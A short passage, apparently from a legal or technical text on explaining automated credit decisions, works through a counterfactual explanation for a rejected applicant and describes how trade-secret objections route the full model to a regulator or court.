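For credit scoring, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the running example, the rejected applicant at (0.2, 0.4) has local weights of zero for both features. The bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the application if x1 had been above 0.85, or if x2 had been above 0.825, with the other feature unchanged. This explanation is exact and takes one sentence, but the bank has to look beyond the applicant's own linear piece to find the thresholds.

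An applicant cannot check such a sentence without access to the model. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A judge or regulator could therefore examine the full formula even if the applicant gets only a short explanation.
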